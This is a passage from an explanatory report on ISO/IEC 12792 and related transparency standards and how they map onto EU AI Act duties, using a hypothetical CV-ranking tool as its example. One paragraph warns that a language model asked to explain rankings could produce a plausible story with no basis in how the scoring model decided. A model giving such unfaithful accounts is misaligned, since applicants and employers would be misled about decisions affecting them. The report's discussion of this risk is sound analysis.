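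The two also overlap when a supplier documents the explanations themselves. ISO/IEC 12792 has no heading specifically for explanation methods, but Sorrel's maker could describe its method under "Capabilities" and the method's weaknesses under "Functional limitations". A useful entry would cover how the tool produces its reasons, how the firm tested them, and for which applicants they are least reliable.

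The entry should also state whether the reasons given actually affected the ranking. ISO/IEC distinguishes between a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a *justification*, which is merely sufficient to support it. An explanation can be based on either. Suppose the applicant lacks a certificate that the job requires, but Sorrel never checked for it. The missing certificate could justify the low ranking, but it didn't cause it, so an applicant who then earned the certificate might get the same ranking next time.

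### Testing whether explanations are accurate and useful

ISO/IEC accepts that an explanation for an end user can prioritise comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Some simplification is unavoidable, but readers need to know how much it reduces accuracy. TS 6254 defines one relevant measure, *behavioural accuracy*, as how closely the system's actual decisions match the results an explanation leads people to expect.

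Suppose Sorrel's maker offers a simple global explanation: applicants with less than five years' experience end up in the bottom half, and all others in the top half. The firm checks this rule on 1,000 CVs, and it predicts the correct half for 900 (90%). Among the 100 CVs with long career breaks, however, it is right for only 60. The overall figure does not show this weakness for one group, and the same is true of the tool's overall error rate.

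Even a high match does not prove that the explanation is right about the cause. People who graduated earlier tend to have more experience, so a rule about graduation year might predict the rankings just as well. The firm could test this by changing the years of experience on a CV, leaving everything else the same, and ranking it again. If large changes on many CVs do not affect the rankings, experience is probably not the cause.

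A 2023 review by Nannini and colleagues concluded that explanation methods often had low fidelity, meaning that they did not accurately reflect the model. The methods could also give inconsistent results, and changes to the input could disrupt them. The review also reported that people misread explanations or accepted them because they confirmed what they already believed. The methods may have improved in the three years since, so these findings are a reason to test a current method rather than evidence that it fails.

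Explanations written by large language models need particular care because, as Nannini and colleagues warned, they might not be factual. If Sorrel's maker asked Quern to write a paragraph about each ranking, Quern could write a plausible story without having any information about how the scoring model reached its result. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 covers the danger of convincing explanations in an annex on concerns and limitations, which has headings on confirmation bias, over-interpretation, "excessive persuasion" and information overload.

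Whether an explanation helps its users is a separate question from its accuracy. Suppose the firm gives two groups of recruiters the same 100 rankings, of which 24 are wrong, and shows explanations only to the second group. For simplicity, assume that overruling a ranking always makes a wrong one right and a right one wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rankings that recruiters overrule | 10 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
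| Right rankings that recruiters overrule | 5 of 76 | 20 of 76 |
| Correct rankings at the end | 81 | 72 |

With explanations, the recruiters in this invented trial catch six more errors, but they also reject 15 more good rankings, and the final result is worse. If the firm reported only the first row, an employer would reasonably conclude that the explanations had helped.

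## What the standard can do for compliance with the EU AI Act

If Sorrel's maker sells its tool in the EU, the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will determine much of what it has to disclose. The Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The maker is a *provider*, the Act's term for whoever puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and an employer that uses Sorrel is a *deployer*. ISO/IEC 12792 can help the provider collect and label most of the information that the Act requires. But it does not specify how much disclosure is enough, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

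### The duties and their dates

| Provision | Duty | Who receives the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems write technical documentation | Authorities and notified bodies (independent assessors) | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems write instructions for use | Deployers | Same dates |
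| Article 50 | Providers tell people that they are dealing with AI, and mark synthetic content; deployers disclose deepfakes and some biometric uses | People who encounter the system or its content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by systems already on the market |
| Article 53, Annexes XI and XII | Providers of general-purpose models document them | Authorities on request, and firms that build on the model | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
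| Article 86 | Deployers explain individual decisions | The person affected | Less certain (see below) |

Most of these high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU separated this "AI Omnibus" from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would apply in time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2028 for AI embedded in products under EU safety law. Employment tools such as Sorrel are in the first group, as National Law Review notes.

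The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) described the Commission's original proposal to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The adopted law has fixed dates instead, so providers can't count on another delay if the standards are late.

A high-risk system already on the market before the date when the rules start to apply to it generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. If Sorrel's maker replaced Quern with a different language model in 2028, that change might well bring Sorrel under the rules.

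Article 86 concerns the same Annex III systems as the duties of providers, but it is in a different chapter, so it is less clear that it also applies only from December 2027.

### Matching the Act to the standard

The Act requires providers to prepare technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The instructions for use are written for deployers and must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear information" that they can understand. A taxonomy is useful here because both documents can draw on the same records.

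The matches below are the author's own interpretation. They come from comparing the Act with the standard's headings and overview, so checking the detailed entries could show that some matches are closer or weaker than they appear here.

| The Act requires | Closest part of ISO/IEC 12792 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 13(3)** | | |
| (a) Provider's identity and contact details | Clause 8: basic information | Close |
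| (b)(i) Intended purpose | Clause 8: intended purposes | Close |
| (b)(ii) Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Clause 8: quality and performance; clause 9: functional correctness | Close for accuracy, uncertain for the rest |
| (b)(iii) Circumstances that may cause risks, including foreseeable misuse | Clause 8: functional limitations, precluded uses | Partial |
| (b)(iv), (vii) Information for explaining and interpreting outputs | Clause 8: capabilities, expected inputs and outputs | Partial |
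| (b)(v) Performance for specific groups | Clause 9: functional correctness; clause 10: biases and limitations | Partial |
| (b)(vi) Input specifications and relevant facts about the datasets | Clause 8: expected inputs and outputs; clause 10 | Close |
| (c) Changes that the provider planned in advance | Clause 9: evolutive systems | Partial |
| (d) Human oversight measures | Clause 8: recommended and precluded uses | Partial |
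| (e) Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | Clause 9: hardware and computation | Partial |
| (f) How deployers can collect, store and interpret logs | Clause 8: logging and storing | Close |
| **Annex IV** | | |
| 2(c) How the software components fit together | Clause 8: system decomposition | Close |
| 2(d) Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of training data | Clause 10: provenance, preparation | Close |
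| 2(g) Test procedures and results, with dated and signed reports | Clause 8: verification and validation processes | Partial |
| 5 Risk management system | Clause 8: organizational processes | Partial |

The close matches are mostly descriptive facts, such as what the system is for and where its data came from. The partial matches tend to involve risk or a decision about how to run the system. For example, Sorrel's documentation rules out rejecting applicants without human review. Under point (d), its maker would also have to describe the measures that make this review work, such as a screen where recruiters can compare the extracted facts with the CV.

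The standard's entry concerns changes that happen without the developer's action, whereas point (c) of the Act's list requires the provider to list changes it had already decided on when it first assessed the system. A planned quarterly retraining would belong in the instructions even if Sorrel did not change between updates.

The Act also leaves much less room to withhold information than the standard does. Clause 5.3 of the standard would let Sorrel's maker weigh the drawbacks of publishing the system's 32% error rate for CVs with long career breaks. Article 13 of the Act requires performance figures for specific groups "when appropriate", and a provider would struggle to argue that a known gap of this size was irrelevant to an employer. Trade secrets are also a weaker excuse for withholding technical documentation, because the authorities that receive it have to keep it confidential.

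### What each one leaves out

The standard covers several subjects that Article 13 does not require in instructions for use, including labour practices, the pay of data labellers, water footprint and who funded a dataset. Some of this information is useful for other duties under the Act. Under Article 26, an employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work, and an entry on labour practices could help it do so. Annex XI requires the known or estimated energy consumption of a general-purpose model, which is similar to the standard's environmental entries but narrower.

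The Act also contains duties that documentation can't satisfy. If Sorrel's maker added a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, Article 50 would require it to design the chatbot so that applicants learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A description under "Capabilities" would not reach an applicant who only sees the chat window. A provider whose system generates images has to put a machine-readable mark on the output, and describing the mark in the documentation is no substitute. For these duties, the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking, both of which Cobalt describes, are more useful than ISO/IEC 12792.

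Article 86 lets a rejected applicant ask the employer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in an individual decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The taxonomy supplies only background for such an explanation, and the explanation methods in TS 6254 are more relevant. The employer depends on the provider because it can't easily reconstruct the reasons for Sorrel's output if the tool never displayed any.

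The standard's modular rule fits the Act well for general-purpose models. Annex XII lists what a model's provider must give to firms that build the model into their own systems, and those firms can refer to this information in their own documentation. However, Sorrel's maker may not get it from Quern's developer, because the Act exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duties in Annexes XI and XII, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The exemption requires open weights and also depends on the licence and on what else the developer publishes. Even an exempt developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Sorrel's maker would still have to complete its own technical documentation, including how it used Quern.

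### From the Commission's request to a presumption of conformity

The Act sets out what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to *harmonised standards*. These are European standards that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman on 12 February 2026, and for AI it works roughly as follows:

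1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC. It issued its first AI request in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, which covers the requirements for high-risk systems.
2. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law, but do not vote.
3. The Commission checks each draft for eligibility. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone with an interest can comment through a national standards body.
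4. CEN and CENELEC's members vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

The standard gains legal effect only at the last step. A provider that follows it then has a *presumption of conformity* with the requirements the standard covers, meaning that authorities assume the provider has met them. The standard remains voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method has to show that the method is good enough. EU member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference.

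EN ISO/IEC 12792 is a European standard but does not appear to be a harmonised one. In its February reply, the Commission stated that the Official Journal did not yet cite any of the standards the Commission had requested for the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC text gives "None" under directives or regulations. A provider that wants to rely on any standard should check the current list in the Official Journal, since the Commission can add to it.

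The content of ISO/IEC 12792 is a bigger obstacle than the missing citation. Soon after the Act became law, the Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, set out what it expected from the standards in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*. The paper ruled out a presumption of conformity for documents that contain only guidance and recommendations. One criterion on the Commission's own checklist is that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. ISO/IEC 12792 would have trouble meeting that criterion because it is a taxonomy that lets each organisation decide what to disclose.

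The JRC was more positive about using the taxonomy as a starting point. It expected that the taxonomy, then unfinished, could be "a solid foundation" if it covered everything the Act requires, including risks to individuals and society. Further standards could then specify how the documents should be structured and which criteria they must meet. The JRC wanted the resulting information to be comprehensive, meaningful, accessible and understandable, which are four of the five adjectives in the London workshop's definition of transparency.

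Judging by the headings alone, the JRC's condition looks only partly met, because many of the partial matches in the table above concern risk. The Commission has previously judged another international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, unsuitable for the Act's quality management rules, because its definition of "risk" and the purpose of the management system it describes differ fundamentally from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for those rules.

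Sorrel's maker can still mention ISO/IEC 12792 in its technical documentation. If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a detailed description of how it met the requirements, including a list of any other relevant standards it used. An authority would learn how the maker organised its information, but would still have to judge the information itself.

### The European standard on transparency

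JTC 21 is writing the missing requirements in a separate document, prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft). According to the scope reproduced in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems". It is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

In late 2025, according to ETUC, part 1 of prEN 18229 covered logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 covered accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 expected to send part 1 to public enquiry on 23 January 2026. By the end of May, it had split part 1 into three parts, one for each subject. The logging part went to enquiry on 28 May, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists a September 2026 draft of the human oversight part.

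The stage of the transparency part is harder to establish. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed it as under development in July 2026, but gave the same label to the logging part, which was already at enquiry. The reason for the split is also unclear. One practical advantage is that each part now corresponds to a single article of the Act (12, 13 or 14), so a dispute over human oversight need not delay the rules on transparency.

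The logging part of CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* gives an idea of what the transparency part may look like. Unlike the ISO/IEC 12792 taxonomy, it states what the system and its provider "shall" do. For instance, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider has to keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and its cause. The draft also has an Annex ZA, which links its clauses to the Act. A standard needs such an annex before the Commission can cite it.

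It is uncertain whether prEN 18229-2 cites ISO/IEC 12792. The logging draft incorporates ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, into its requirements by reference. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this as a deliberate division of labour in which ISO and IEC supply the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the law. If JTC 21 does the same for transparency, prEN 18229-2 could take the definition of functional limitations from ISO/IEC 12792 and require providers to state these limitations for each group of users, which would give parts of the taxonomy legal effect. However, the logging draft has its own clauses on technical documentation and instructions for use, and ISO/IEC 12792 is not among the three standards its requirements depend on.

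CEN plans to publish the logging part on 30 May 2027, only about six months before the rules for Annex III systems apply, and the Commission must then assess and cite it. If the transparency part follows a similar timetable, Sorrel's maker will have to design most of its documentation before it knows the final requirements. It can reasonably start with the taxonomy in the meantime, because facts about data and testing are difficult to recover later. The Commission has said it could issue guidance to fill gaps, but in February 2026 it had no plans for common specifications, the technical rules it can adopt itself when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate.

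### The dispute over openness

Outsiders can't easily follow the work on prEN 18229-2, because CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the meeting minutes.

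The group was also concerned about who writes the standards. It found that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies or consultancies, and only 9% civil society (Euronews, 2025). The Commission replied with the results of a JTC 21 questionnaire, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. These figures do not settle whom the members represent, because the second combines four groups and the Commission holds no official statistics on the question.

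The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect and is not part of EU law until the Official Journal cites it. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which rely on selling standards. It also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to the committee, because they would exclude AI providers whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

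That last argument is a good reason not to ban industry experts, but a weak reason to keep their employers' names secret. A list of affiliations would let readers judge the balance of interests without removing anyone from the committee. The law on access to documents is also less settled than the Commission suggested. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The Court had not decided whether the same applied to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

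Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC appears to have replied publicly by early December.

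The Commission may soon have another way to act on the request. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the current regulation on European standardisation, including the transparency duties it places on standards bodies.
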